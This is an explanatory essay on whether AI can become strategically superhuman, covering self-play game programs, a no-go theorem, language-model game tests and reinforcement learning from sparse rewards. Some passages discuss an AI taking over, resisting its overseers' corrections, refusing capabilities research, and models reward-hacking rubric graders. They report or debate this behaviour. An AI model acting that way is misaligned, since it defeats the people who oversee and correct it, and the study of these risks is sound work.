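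*The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (Lee, 2024) gives a separate reason to expect a real gap. The human brain has tens of billions of neurons, yet people struggle to add 3,141,593 and 2,718,282 in their heads, because their prehistoric ancestors had no need to add large numbers. Lee suspects that people are inefficient at engineering for a similar reason. Once one person had invented a better spear, everyone else could copy it. But good judgement about long-term consequences helped every individual survive, so natural selection favoured it much more strongly. If so, AI might overtake human engineers well before it overtakes human strategists.

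Seth Herd, another writer on AI, replied that people learn most of their wisdom from stories of others' successes and failures, and that an AI can learn from those too, in some respects faster. Lee answered that the stories are a biased sample, since people pass on surprising events and leave out details that contradict their beliefs. Lee's argument is also weaker at the largest scale, because evolution shaped people to deal with small groups, not alliances of states or companies with 100,000 employees. The human head start may therefore be smallest in the contests that matter most for Weinstein-Raun's threshold.

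An AI that excels at mathematics might still have some of the abilities that strategy requires. Hamilton's programme required persisting with a plan whose value was uncertain for a long time, and an AI that can do that in mathematics may be able to do it elsewhere. But proving theorems gives no practice at predicting rivals, because mathematics has no opponent who adapts.

### Hiring or persuading others to do the rest

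Weinstein-Raun's point about getting a person to solve the Rubik's cube extends to larger jobs. An AI that runs a company well can hire engineers to design its bridges and canvassers to talk to voters. *Superintelligence 8* notes that an AI could also use one skill to gain another, such as using strong research skills to build social skills for itself. A participant in that discussion suggested that, conversely, an AI with superhuman powers of manipulation could get human researchers to improve it.

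An agent can buy abilities only while other people allow it. One member of the reading group feared that the owners of a trading AI that gathered trillions of dollars could use the money to gain other kinds of power. Another thought the world would shut down its stock markets before letting a single trader dominate them to that extent.

Strategy is also harder to buy than engineering, for the reason Barak and Edelman's line illustrates. A company that knows nothing about bridges can pay an independent engineer to test a design before construction starts. A company with poor strategic judgement has no such test for a plan, so if two advisers recommend opposite plans, it needs some of the judgement it lacks to choose between them. An AI strategist can therefore make up for poor engineering skills more easily than an AI engineer can make up for poor planning.

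But Lee points out that an AI able to build self-replicating machines might take over the world with no better grasp of strategy than a chatbot has. It might also build a second AI that was a better strategist and, through poor judgement, give it the wrong goals. Lee concludes, more hopefully, that people would have a better chance of controlling an AI that is weak at strategy.

### Should anyone build strategic AI on purpose?

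Gooen thinks that people should build AI intellectuals, and that few are trying. The public intellectuals whom Gooen's circle trusts most work mainly from public information and careful analysis, which software could plausibly imitate. Gooen therefore believes developers could build useful AI intellectuals with existing technology. One commenter replied that testing them would be the tricky part.

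Gooen doesn't expect such advisers to transform the world quickly. Organisations often succeed because they have a monopoly or execute a long list of details well. Many bad decisions come from conflicts of interest, and often someone had recommended the right course and been ignored. Gooen guesses that improving a company's overall strategy by 20% might add only 0.5% to its profit growth. People would also take time to trust the advice. Even if AI were going to transform the world within five years, Gooen thinks AI intellectuals might need three of those years to become capable and trusted.

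This slow spread is part of Gooen's case for safety. An adviser about twice as good as the best human intellectuals could be more honest than they are and at least as good at spotting dangers from AI. Gooen accepts that an adviser a hundred times as good might be dangerous, and recommends building the weaker kind and using it to decide what to do next.

But Gooen also calls AI intellectuals potentially "one of our best defenses against a dangerous world". They can't be much of a defence if better strategy usually changes little. Gooen could reply that a few decisions matter far more than the average one, and the German decision of 1917 supports that. But then a strategic AI would also be more powerful than the profit estimate suggests.

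Dai's proposal concerns one such decision, whether to let AI systems build better AI systems in a rapid cycle (recursive self-improvement). Dai had hoped to make AIs philosophically competent enough to guide people through the arrival of more powerful AI, but came to think this might be too hard. Strategically competent AIs might instead recognise that they are not yet good enough at philosophy, or at aligning their successors with human goals, to go ahead safely. They could then help persuade people to pause and help carry out the pause.

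Other writers had suggested that AIs should refuse to do this research. Dai objects that the AIs might not be competent enough to see why they should refuse, just as many human researchers don't refuse, and that an AI company would treat refusal as a fault and train it away. By contrast, an AI that gives honest advice to people who want it is not disobeying anyone.

But the company could train away the advice too. One commenter on Dai's post feared that developers would teach their AIs to underestimate the risks. Another objected that plenty of people already understand the danger but lack the means to coordinate the world. This commenter expected AIs to have more influence than those people, but thought they would mostly bring about a stop only by taking over first.

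Better advice could still help if companies were racing mainly because each doubted that the others would stop. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, argues that advisers with reliable, shared methods of finding the truth could identify such a danger and help people respond together. If everyone trusted the warning and knew that others did too, each company might prefer to pause as long as the rest did. In his later essay, Goldhaber warns that this could fail if different groups relied on different AIs, because some would listen to cautious advisers while others raced ahead. If a company gains by racing no matter what its rivals do, advice is not enough and somebody has to enforce the pause.

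The most serious worry about both proposals is that strategy may be the only ability an AI still lacks to take over. Lee's superhuman engineer, for example, might already have the technical skill to defeat people and lack only the judgement to use it. Improving its strategy would then remove the last obstacle. Dai acknowledges that the effort could backfire by helping unaligned AIs "take over more easily".

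Keeping the AI as an adviser would reduce this risk, but by less than Gooen's division between judging and acting suggests. To warn people about a takeover, an adviser has to understand how one would work, which is most of what Carlsmith means by strategic awareness. Someone could then connect the adviser to software that carries out its plans. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* points to a tension between strategic competence and corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it. The more an AI's judgement surpasses its overseers', the more often it will have reason to think their corrections are mistakes.

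Several of Dai's readers expected strategic competence to improve along with general capability whether or not anyone worked on it. If they are right, the proposals would add little danger or benefit. Deliberate work matters if it improves strategic ability sooner, and whether that helps depends on whether the AI already shares people's goals. Better strategy would make an AI that does a more useful ally and one that doesn't a more capable opponent, and the people improving it may not know which they have.

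## What do machine victories in strategy games show?

Strategy games, unlike mathematics, give an AI practice at predicting rivals. Programs now beat the best people at Go, poker, Stratego and several others, so machines can learn to outwit capable opponents. How far this skill would carry over to business or politics depends on how the programs learned it, and the most successful method relies on conditions that few real contests meet.

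### How self-play works

Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing very many games against copies of itself. It starts with a neural network that takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each legal move, and an estimate of the chance of winning. At first, both are close to random. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The network plays a large batch of games against itself, picking moves at random according to its own probabilities.
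2. The training program compares how each move turned out with what the network had predicted.
3. It raises the probability of moves that turned out better than predicted and lowers the probability of the others.
4. It corrects the network's estimates of winning, and the improved network plays the next batch.

Suppose the network estimated a 30% chance of winning and the program then won. Counting a win as 1, the difference between the result and the estimate is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the program becomes considerably more likely to play the moves it made in that game. If the estimate had been 90%, the difference would be only 0.1 and those moves would become only slightly more likely. The opponent improves as fast as the learner does, and nobody has to supply examples of good play.

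In games with hidden information, a network trained by self-play can cycle through the same strategies. If it mostly plays rock, it learns to beat itself with paper, then with scissors, then with rock again. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues prevented this in their Stratego program, Ataraxos, by penalising the network for straying too far from random play (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). They started with a strong penalty and large changes to the network, and reduced both as training went on.

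Search adds further calculation during the game. The program plays possible moves forward from the current position and favours those that lead to good positions. This is fairly simple in chess, where both players can see everything. It is harder in Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker.

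Ataraxos therefore uses another network, trained on its self-play games, to guess what the opponent's hidden pieces are. It draws many guesses, each covering all the hidden pieces, and uses them to simulate up to 40 moves of play after each candidate move. It then averages the estimated chances of winning for each candidate and becomes more likely to choose the better moves. This takes about 1.26 seconds per move.

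Search raised the program's rating from 2,095 to 2,218 on the Elo scale, which chess also uses. A player with a 123-point advantage should score about 67%. But when the researchers removed the penalty that kept search close to the network's normal play, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the network's rating without search. Without the penalty, the search exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

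### From Go to Generals.io

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, it made a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained by self-play for 40 days and rediscovered the corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study. In poker, where opponents' cards are hidden, Libratus beat champions at the two-player game in 2017 with bets much larger than experts then made, and Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019.

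Stratego took longer. Google DeepMind (2022) announced that its program DeepNash had reached the top three on the largest online Stratego platform. DeepNash did not use the usual kind of search, which DeepMind thought could not handle so much hidden information. The ranking was a poor guide to DeepNash's strength. According to Sokota and colleagues, most players had already left the platform, and those who remained did not know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 of 28 demonstration games but lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Pim Niemeijer.

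Niemeijer has won four world championships, and no active player has won more. Ataraxos played him 20 times over three weeks. Some of the conditions favoured him. He earned extra money for each win, and he knew the program would not adapt, so any weakness he found would remain in the next game. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% counting each draw as half a win. It then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

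Players reported that the AI's pieces were hard to identify from their movements, and that it used some bluffs people consider far too risky. An AI built with the same techniques also beat three of the four top-ranked players of Barrage, a quicker version of Stratego with eight pieces a side.

Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Ataraxos played about 160 million games in training, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash. Much of the saving came from a fast simulator, an artificial environment in which a program can try actions, score them and start again at little cost.

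*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) applied similar methods to an online war game. Players spread armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, but they can see only the cells they own and the ones next to them. They can feint on one side and attack on the other. Capturing a castle uses up 40 to 50 units, which weakens a player for a while, but the castle then produces new units for the rest of the game.

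The researchers rewarded the agent only at the end of each game, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and games averaged about 730 turns. An untrained agent moves at random and almost never captures a distant base, so it would have learned nothing from these rewards. The researchers therefore started with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and gradually increased the distance to between 17 and 28 steps. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

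Over two months on the game's public ladder, the agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%, and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 69.6% of its games against people in the highest rating band. It beat the player the community regards as the best of all time by 189 games to 67, and the other top-rated player by 32 to 18.

The agent had to work out where the enemy base was likely to be, and one part of its network seems to have learned to track this. Straka and colleagues divided the map into 64 blocks and checked which block received most of this part's attention after the two armies had met but before the base was visible. That block contained the base on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

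Turns in Generals.io last half a second, so some of the agent's advantage may come from never hesitating or pressing the wrong key. The Stratego result is better evidence of good judgement, because each player had 15 minutes of thinking time plus three seconds per move.

### Why an equilibrium policy is safe with two players

These programs can beat opponents they have never faced after practising only against themselves. This would be surprising in most contests, but the mathematics of two-player zero-sum games explains it. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses policy x and the second uses policy y. The second player's average payoff is then −u(x, y).

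Suppose that x\* and y\* form an equilibrium, and call the first player's payoff v. The second player cannot gain by switching from y\* to anything else. Since the second player's gains are the first player's losses, no switch can push the first player below v:

u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*) = v, for every policy y.

The first player therefore gets at least v against any opponent, even one who has read the policy. By the same argument, the second player can guarantee at least −v by using y\*. If each player takes each role equally often, one who always follows the equilibrium averages at least (v − v) ÷ 2 = 0, and so cannot lose on average.

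In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each option at random a third of the time. This breaks even on average against everyone, including a person who always plays rock and would lose every round to paper. An equilibrium policy protects a player from losing on average but does not find the best way to beat a particular opponent. It still wins often in games like Stratego, because people make mistakes there that hurt their chances even against an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them.

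Trained networks only approximate an equilibrium, so they don't get the full guarantee. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play from perfect play, which means choosing a best move from every legal position. It studies Connect Four and Chomp, two games that computers can solve exactly, and notes that an agent may win most of its games and still miss the best line of play. Niemeijer's one win could be due to a flaw in Ataraxos or to luck, since even a perfect Stratego player would lose some games.

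### Why the guarantee fails elsewhere

The argument fails with three players, even if the game is still zero-sum. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them $1. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by changing policy alone, so this is an equilibrium, and each player averages zero. Now suppose two of them secretly toss a single coin and both play the result. The third player is the odd one out half the time and loses $1 per round on average, whatever policy they use. An equilibrium only rules out gains from changing policy alone, so two players can still gain by changing together.

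Pluribus won at six-player poker without any such guarantee. But poker's rules forbid alliances, which companies and governments often form.

Shared interests cause a different problem. Suppose two companies each choose between two technical standards, and each earns 10 if they match and nothing if they don't. Matching on either standard is an equilibrium. An agent that practised with copies of itself might settle on the first standard and score perfectly, then meet a partner who had settled on the second and earn nothing.

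Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points out of a possible 25 in the two-player version, a record for an AI. But its partner was a copy of itself that had learned the same conventions, so the score does not measure how well it would play with a person.

In Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, seven players form alliances around shared interests. They negotiate in private, then write down their orders and reveal them all at once. Players usually need one another's support to take territory, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. A message can therefore change what happens in the game if its reader believes it. A lie that wins territory also makes the next agreement harder to reach.

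Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, combined a language model with a planning system. The planner predicted what each player would do in light of the conversation and chose Cicero's orders, and the language model wrote messages to fit the plan. The developers used records of human games to keep Cicero's play close to what people do and would understand, because copies of an agent that train only against each other can settle on expectations that people don't share.

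Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Dharna and colleagues count natural-language negotiation among the successes of reinforcement learning, and Cicero's result supports this. But that result is weaker than the one in Stratego, where the machine clearly beat the strongest human player available.

### The no-go theorem

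A mathematical result from the same year appears to limit how good an AI can be in games with shared interests. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, proved that a superhuman AI cannot exist under certain conditions. The proof concerns two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened. An AI is defined as superhuman if it outperforms a representative human in at least one game, is never outperformed in any game, and never plays a strategy that experts would judge below average for people. One player outperforms the other if it gets a higher average payoff when each plays both roles equally often.

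The theorem assumes that the human can read the AI's strategy at any time and always chooses the best reply to it, and that the AI cannot predict the human.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The total payoff grows each time someone continues, but each player does better by stopping just before the other does. On the last move, the player does better by stopping. Expecting this, the other player does better by stopping one move earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier move, so players who follow it stop immediately. In experiments, people overwhelmingly continue when the game is long, and they earn more as a result.

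The AI fails whichever way it plays. If it stops on the first move with a probability above 0.75, its average payoff in a ten-move game is less than 2 × 0.75 + 12 × 0.25 = 4.5, even if everything else goes as well as possible. Ismail treats any payoff below half the number of moves, here 5, as below average. If the AI stops there less often, a human who has read its strategy can stop just before the AI would and take the larger share.

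Ismail acknowledges that a superhuman AI remains possible if any one of the three assumptions fails. King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) treats the three assumptions and the existence of such an AI as four claims, only three of which can be true at once.

At least two of the assumptions look doubtful in real contests. Companies and governments keep their strategies secret, and a human who obtained an AI's code would still have to work out the best reply, which might take as much computing as the AI used. People are also partly predictable. An AI could make useful forecasts from records of what people have done before, without digitally copying a human brain, which is Ismail's main worry. Weinstein-Raun puts predicting people first among the skills of a strategically superhuman agent, so the theorem excludes one of that agent's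 main abilities.

The definition also requires an AI to come out ahead of the other players, which strategic superiority does not always require. If an AI earns 9 in a centipede game and its human partner earns 11, the AI has been outperformed, even though it did much better than the 2 it would have earned by stopping at once. A strategically superhuman agent only has to achieve more than the best human groups would in its place.

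The theorem gives a reason to value openness. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent with an exact equilibrium policy can publish it without losing anything. But when the players' interests overlap, people who can read an agent's strategy may be able to take advantage of it. Ismail therefore recommends making research on superhuman AI widely accessible.

### How well do language models play?

An agent trained by self-play can usually play only the game it practised. Language models learn mainly from human writing, so they can attempt any game described to them. Researchers have tested them in simple games from economics, computer war games and simulated international crises.

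Kader and Lee gave three economic games to six models, three of which were specially trained to reason before answering. They usually collected 100 independent answers from each model, as if testing 100 people, and compared them with published results from human experiments. They used the answers to estimate how many steps ahead each group was reasoning about the other players.

In the game of guessing two thirds of the average, OpenAI's o1 reasoned about 4.4 steps ahead, more than people typically do. Kader and Lee changed the target to four thirds of the average, so that each further step led to a higher number instead of a lower one. The logic was the same, but o1 reasoned only about one step ahead. Kader and Lee suspect the models had mostly read about the two-thirds version.

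People did better in the money request game. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, which would bring in 39, and one who expects 19 should ask for 18. On one measure, people averaged about 3.1 steps of this reasoning and no model averaged more than 1.2, but on another measure one of Google's models was roughly level with people.

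Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models on 13 games, 30 times each, and tried to separate a model's depth of reasoning from the effects of how a game was set up. They reported that 17 models beat the human benchmark, but the 17 include versions of models given an extra instruction to reason step by step, and the comparison with people covers only one game.

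Results varied widely across the other games. OpenAI's o1 scored 4.7 steps in a basic zero-sum game but 0.1 in a game resembling the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is tempted to betray the other. Telling Claude 3 Opus to reason step by step raised its score from 1.1 to 4.3 in the zero-sum game but lowered it from 3.4 to 0.3 in a cooperative game.

The models in both studies are old, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do today. The studies also measure depth of reasoning, which is not the same as winning, as the guessing game shows.

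More recent models have played longer games. In *TextCraft* (2026), language models compete in a strategy game about building and using armies. GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 games, 93 of them with the same opening, which relied on a unit called the marauder. Most attempts to counter this opening failed, but it can be beaten, since Astra used it in all four of its losses. Astra had clearly found an excellent plan, but its record gives less evidence that it could find another after its rivals had studied the first.

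In the 2026 study *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. The tournament of 21 simulated crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash produced about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns, according to King's College London. On each turn, a model had to reflect on the situation and forecast what would happen before acting.

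In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) report that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Threats to use strategic weapons, the most destructive kind, occurred in 76%. Payne called the results "sobering".

Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would behave. They find the escalation unsurprising because the models learned from writing on nuclear strategy that covers threats and resolve at length but backing down only briefly. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, since deterrence depends on being believed, and discuss their doubts in private. A model that learned from the public record could therefore reason fluently about a crisis but badly misjudge the people involved.

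The results do not show whether the models played well. Escalation might have been a good choice under the simulation's rules but disastrous in reality, and there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers to compare the simulation with. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also finds that abstract games between models offer limited insight into real escalation. It instead uses specific scenarios, such as a US-China conflict over Taiwan in 2030, and draws on exercises with human players.

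### What games have that real strategy lacks

Games make strategy easier to learn in at least six ways. Recent systems no longer need some of them.

| Feature of many games | Real strategy | Have AI systems learned to do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Players can see everything | Rivals hide their resources and plans | Yes, in Stratego and Generals.io |
| Frequent signs of progress | Results come late and early signs mislead | Partly: Generals.io rewarded only the final result, but games are short |
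| Two players with opposite interests | Many actors with partly shared interests | Partly, in six-player poker and Diplomacy |
| A fixed list of legal moves | People invent new moves and change the rules | No, for agents trained by self-play |
| An agreed way to decide who won | People dispute what counts as success | No |
| A fast, accurate simulator | Each decision happens once | No |

There is strong evidence that machines can now handle hidden information, which used to look like a major obstacle. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) added another example with Obscuro, the first superhuman program for a form of chess in which players cannot see most of the opponent's pieces. The evidence on long horizons is weaker. A Generals.io game of 730 turns contains many decisions, but it lasts only about six minutes and its rules don't change.

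The fixed list of moves is an important difference between games and real conflicts. In 1917 the German navy's planners had no list of everything Britain could do, and they dismissed convoys and rationing, two of the replies that mattered most. Language models can suggest moves that nobody has listed, which self-play agents cannot. But someone then has to judge whether a suggested move would work, without the fixed rules that would determine this in a game.

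Sokota and colleagues conclude that their methods are practical for problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". A navy could build a reasonable simulator of how many ships its submarines would sink, but would find it much harder to simulate whether a foreign parliament would agree to ration bread. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can use copies of itself as opponents without simulating people, since an equilibrium policy is safe against anyone. In most real contests, the simulator would have to include realistic people, and an agent could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes about them, just as Ataraxos's search exploited the quirks of its own network.

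Without a simulator, an agent would have to learn from far fewer attempts. A company that ran three-year product launches back to back would complete ten in thirty years, while Ataraxos practised on about 160 million games in a week.

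## Can strategy be learned when feedback is slow and rare?

A program that practises on millions of games can lose most of its early ones without harm, but a company or government can't absorb that many failures. Barak and Edelman see this as a basic obstacle to training AI strategists. They argue that if an agent gets a reward only at the end of a long series of actions, the signal it learns from may shrink exponentially as the series gets longer.

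### The dead-end calculation

Suppose a plan has H steps, each step avoids a dead end with probability p, and a single dead end ruins the plan. If the steps are independent, the plan succeeds with probability pᴴ.

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.9, a ten-step plan succeeds about 35% of the time and a hundred-step plan about once in 38,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning makes successful actions more likely, so an agent that has never succeeded has no successes to learn from. Its reward is zero whether it fails at step 1 or step 99.

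*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which an agent needed more than 12 million attempts to succeed once. The paper also proves that, under similar assumptions, the ratio of useful signal to random noise shrinks in proportion to the square root of pᴴ. Averaging over N attempts improves the ratio only by the square root of N, so the number of attempts needed grows as 1/pᴴ, which is again 38,000 in the hundred-step example.

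The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) measures the difficulty in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and an agent that succeeds once in 38,000 attempts gains an average of about 0.0004 bits per attempt. A language model learning to predict existing text can gain about three bits from every token, which is a word or part of a word. An agent that learned only from whether its month-long projects succeeded would gain at most one bit per project.

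Nobody can rerun a real strategic decision, and attempts are slow and expensive. If each step takes a month, a hundred-step plan lasts more than eight years, and an agent that made a fatal mistake in the tenth month might not find out until the end.

Luck then makes the result hard to interpret. Training that rewards every decision in a successful plan also rewards the bad ones. This does little harm over millions of games, because bad moves lead to losses more often than wins, but the errors may not average out over ten product launches. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this problem, describes an experiment in which agents with little feedback fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe behaviour. A company that always chose the safe Plan A from the earlier example would be in a similar trap.

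Developers who can't wait for results could ask people to grade plans instead, as Dai expects. But an AI trained that way learns to write plans that graders find convincing, whether or not they would work. Holtzendorff's memorandum contained precise figures, a deadline and an argument against convoys. A grader who shared its assumptions in January 1917 might well have given it high marks.

### Plans that can survive a mistake

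The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins everything, but many strategic mistakes are less serious. For example, an airline can close a route that loses money and keep the rest of its network.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies an agent that learns from records of past decisions, where each record gives only the final outcome. If the outcome is the sum of what each step contributed, as a company's total profit is, the number of records needed grows with the fourth power of the horizon H, the number of steps. Going from 10 steps to 20 then requires 16 times as many records. If every step has to succeed, the number needed can grow as 2ᴴ, and in that case going from 10 steps to 20 requires about 1,000 times as many.

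Even learning from the sum takes a lot of data. A horizon ten times as long requires 10,000 times as many records, and few industries have that many comparable companies. But this requirement is much easier to meet than the exponential one, so Barak and Edelman's argument applies best to plans with many points of no return, such as an invasion or a coup.

A short plan can also be harder to learn than a long one if its result depends on enough things at once. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under some conditions, agents can learn almost as well from final outcomes as from a reward at every step. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes alone grows exponentially with the number of features that affect the reward.

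### Scoring the stages

An agent needs far fewer attempts when its progress is scored along the way. Suppose the hundred-step plan is divided into ten stages of ten steps, and the agent is told after each stage whether it succeeded. The agent still completes a stage 35% of the time, so it needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.349, or about 2.9, attempts per stage. All ten stages take about 29 stage attempts, compared with 38,000 attempts at the whole plan.

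The figure of 29 holds only if the agent can restart from the stage where it failed, as in a simulator, or has learned to repeat the earlier stages reliably. A company that fails at stage five can rarely go back to the end of stage four, because its money is gone and its rivals have seen what it tried. But it can still learn from the failure. If practice raises the chance of avoiding a dead end at each step from 0.9 to 0.99, the hundred-step plan will succeed 37% of the time.

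Recent experiments confirm that scoring stages helps on longer tasks. Fu and colleagues trained a small language model on artificial maths problems with different numbers of linked steps. They listed the intermediate results in a known solution and rewarded the model for each one it reached. On 16-step problems, this raised the model's success rate from 6% to 42%, while rewarding only the final answer raised it to 8%. On 24-step problems, the model reached 19% when rewarded for stages and 9% when rewarded only for the final answer. On 8-step problems, scoring the stages gave no advantage.

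*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) attributes the gain to learning from partial successes, which a reward for completion alone would treat as total failures. In its experiments with simulated household tasks, 39% to 47% of training attempts were partial successes. Crediting milestones let the agent learn from 82% of attempts, up from 24%. However, these tasks were short by the standards of strategy, since they counted as "long" if they needed at least eight steps.

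The main objection is that a stage score may reward the wrong thing. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues describe this problem in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), where they trained a model on long office tasks. At first, the model almost never completed a task, so it learned too little from a pass-or-fail reward. They tried scoring the opening parts of each attempt separately, but the model learned to do well on those parts instead of finishing. They then switched to a single score for the whole attempt, based mainly on how many of the task's requirements the finished work met.

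Fu and colleagues show that with simple stage rewards, an agent can earn more by collecting many intermediate results than by reaching the goal another way. They fix this by giving an agent that reaches the goal full credit for every stage, including any it skipped. They prove that the best policy under this reward is also the best policy for reaching the goal, provided that some policy can reach it reliably.

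In strategy, it is much harder to know what the stages should be. Fu and colleagues took theirs from worked solutions, but nobody has a worked solution to a war or a new market. Germany's target of sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month was in effect a stage score, and an AI trained on it would have become very good at sinking ships, whether or not that helped win the war. Giving the AI full credit for winning another way would have helped only after it had found another way to win.

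### Rewards that are hard to verify

Since about 2025, researchers have tried to train models on work that has no checkable answer. They write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good response, and have another language model decide which criteria the response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method for medical and science questions. The best version of the method improved results on a medical test by up to 31% relative to training on a judge model's overall ratings. A survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that combining rubrics with checkable answers can work better than either alone.

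A grader using a rubric for business plans might check whether a plan names the main rivals, predicts their responses and defines what would count as failure. A plan could meet all three criteria and still be wrong about the rivals.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that models learn to exploit such gaps. They trained a model with a weak grader and had three stronger models check the grader's decisions. Early in training, all three rejected the grader's decision on 39% of the medical criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. One common way to exploit the grader was to meet only half of a criterion that asked for two things.

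A better grader reduced the rejected share to between 15% and 21%, but did not solve the whole problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who didn't preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubrics before training starts, and describes another method that hides a random selection of the criteria at each step so that the model can't tailor its answers to them. Barak and Edelman expect standard techniques to limit this kind of exploitation where engineers have good measures, such as how much weight a bridge can carry, but strategy has few measures that good.

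Gooen is more optimistic, and points out that AI systems have improved at parts of programming that are hard to verify, such as making code elegant and easy to maintain. Gooen proposes three strong tests of strategic skill:

- predicting what particular experts would conclude about a strategic question after careful thought;
- playing complex strategy games, such as Civilization 5;
- forecasting real events in many fields.

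Evaluators can also use weaker checks, such as looking for factual errors and contradictions, testing the mathematics behind a recommendation, demanding detailed reasons for surprising claims, and seeing whether larger models given more computing power reach the same answer.

Each strong test covers something the others miss, but all have limits. Experts can share a mistake, as many naval experts did about convoys. The game Civilization has fixed rules and a simulator. Forecasting is the closest to reality, but a person can predict events well without knowing how to change them.

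When a commenter objected that an AI strategist would be hard to test, Gooen replied that people should be just as suspicious of human strategists, most of whom would refuse to be tested. That is a good argument for letting an AI compete with human advisers on equal terms, but it helps less with training. Training needs a stricter test than a client choosing once between two advisers does, because it compares many thousands of answers and reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that exploit flaws in the test.

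### Learning about people without interacting with them

Developers could avoid slow experiments by training an AI on what people have already done. Researchers call this "off-policy" learning, because the agent learns from the results of decisions it did not make. Weinstein-Raun points out that an AI that improved itself very quickly would have to rely on this method.

The written record is very large. Barak and Edelman estimate that an average worker takes in about two million tokens a year, while future AI systems will probably train on about a trillion, which would take the worker 500,000 years. They infer that an AI will acquire most of its basic abilities in training and have relatively little left to learn on the job.

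But a record shows only how people responded to choices that someone made. An AI that had read a million negotiations could predict how people answer common offers, but might not be able to predict their answers to an unusual offer, or to one that came from an AI. In Ren and Xie's mathematics, the number of records needed rises in proportion to how much more often the best policy makes a choice than the people in the records did. If the best policy makes some choice ten times as often, the agent may need ten times as many records. If nobody in the records made that choice, the guarantee no longer holds.

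This matters a lot in strategy because an advantage may come from doing something rivals have not tried. The AI could practise against language models that imitate people, but those models would have learned from the same records and might be wrong about the same unusual moves. Weinstein-Raun doubts that this limit would rule out superhuman strategy, which is reasonable if an AI can win by combining familiar moves better than people do, but harder to defend if winning depends on how people would react to something new.

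Forecasting questions offer a way to learn from real events instead of from graders. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes one method:

1. The model reads what people knew at a certain date and makes four separate predictions of the probability of an event.
2. Once the outcome is known, each prediction gets a score that depends on the probability it gave to what actually happened.
3. Training makes the reasoning behind above-average predictions more likely, and the reasoning behind the others less likely.

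Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model search for its own evidence while training on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, but blocked anything published after each question's cutoff date. The model's calibration, or how well its stated probabilities match how often events happen, improved by 30% to 40%. It also learned to make about two searches per question instead of four. It slightly outperformed larger, older models such as Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) had reported similar gains from training on 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones.

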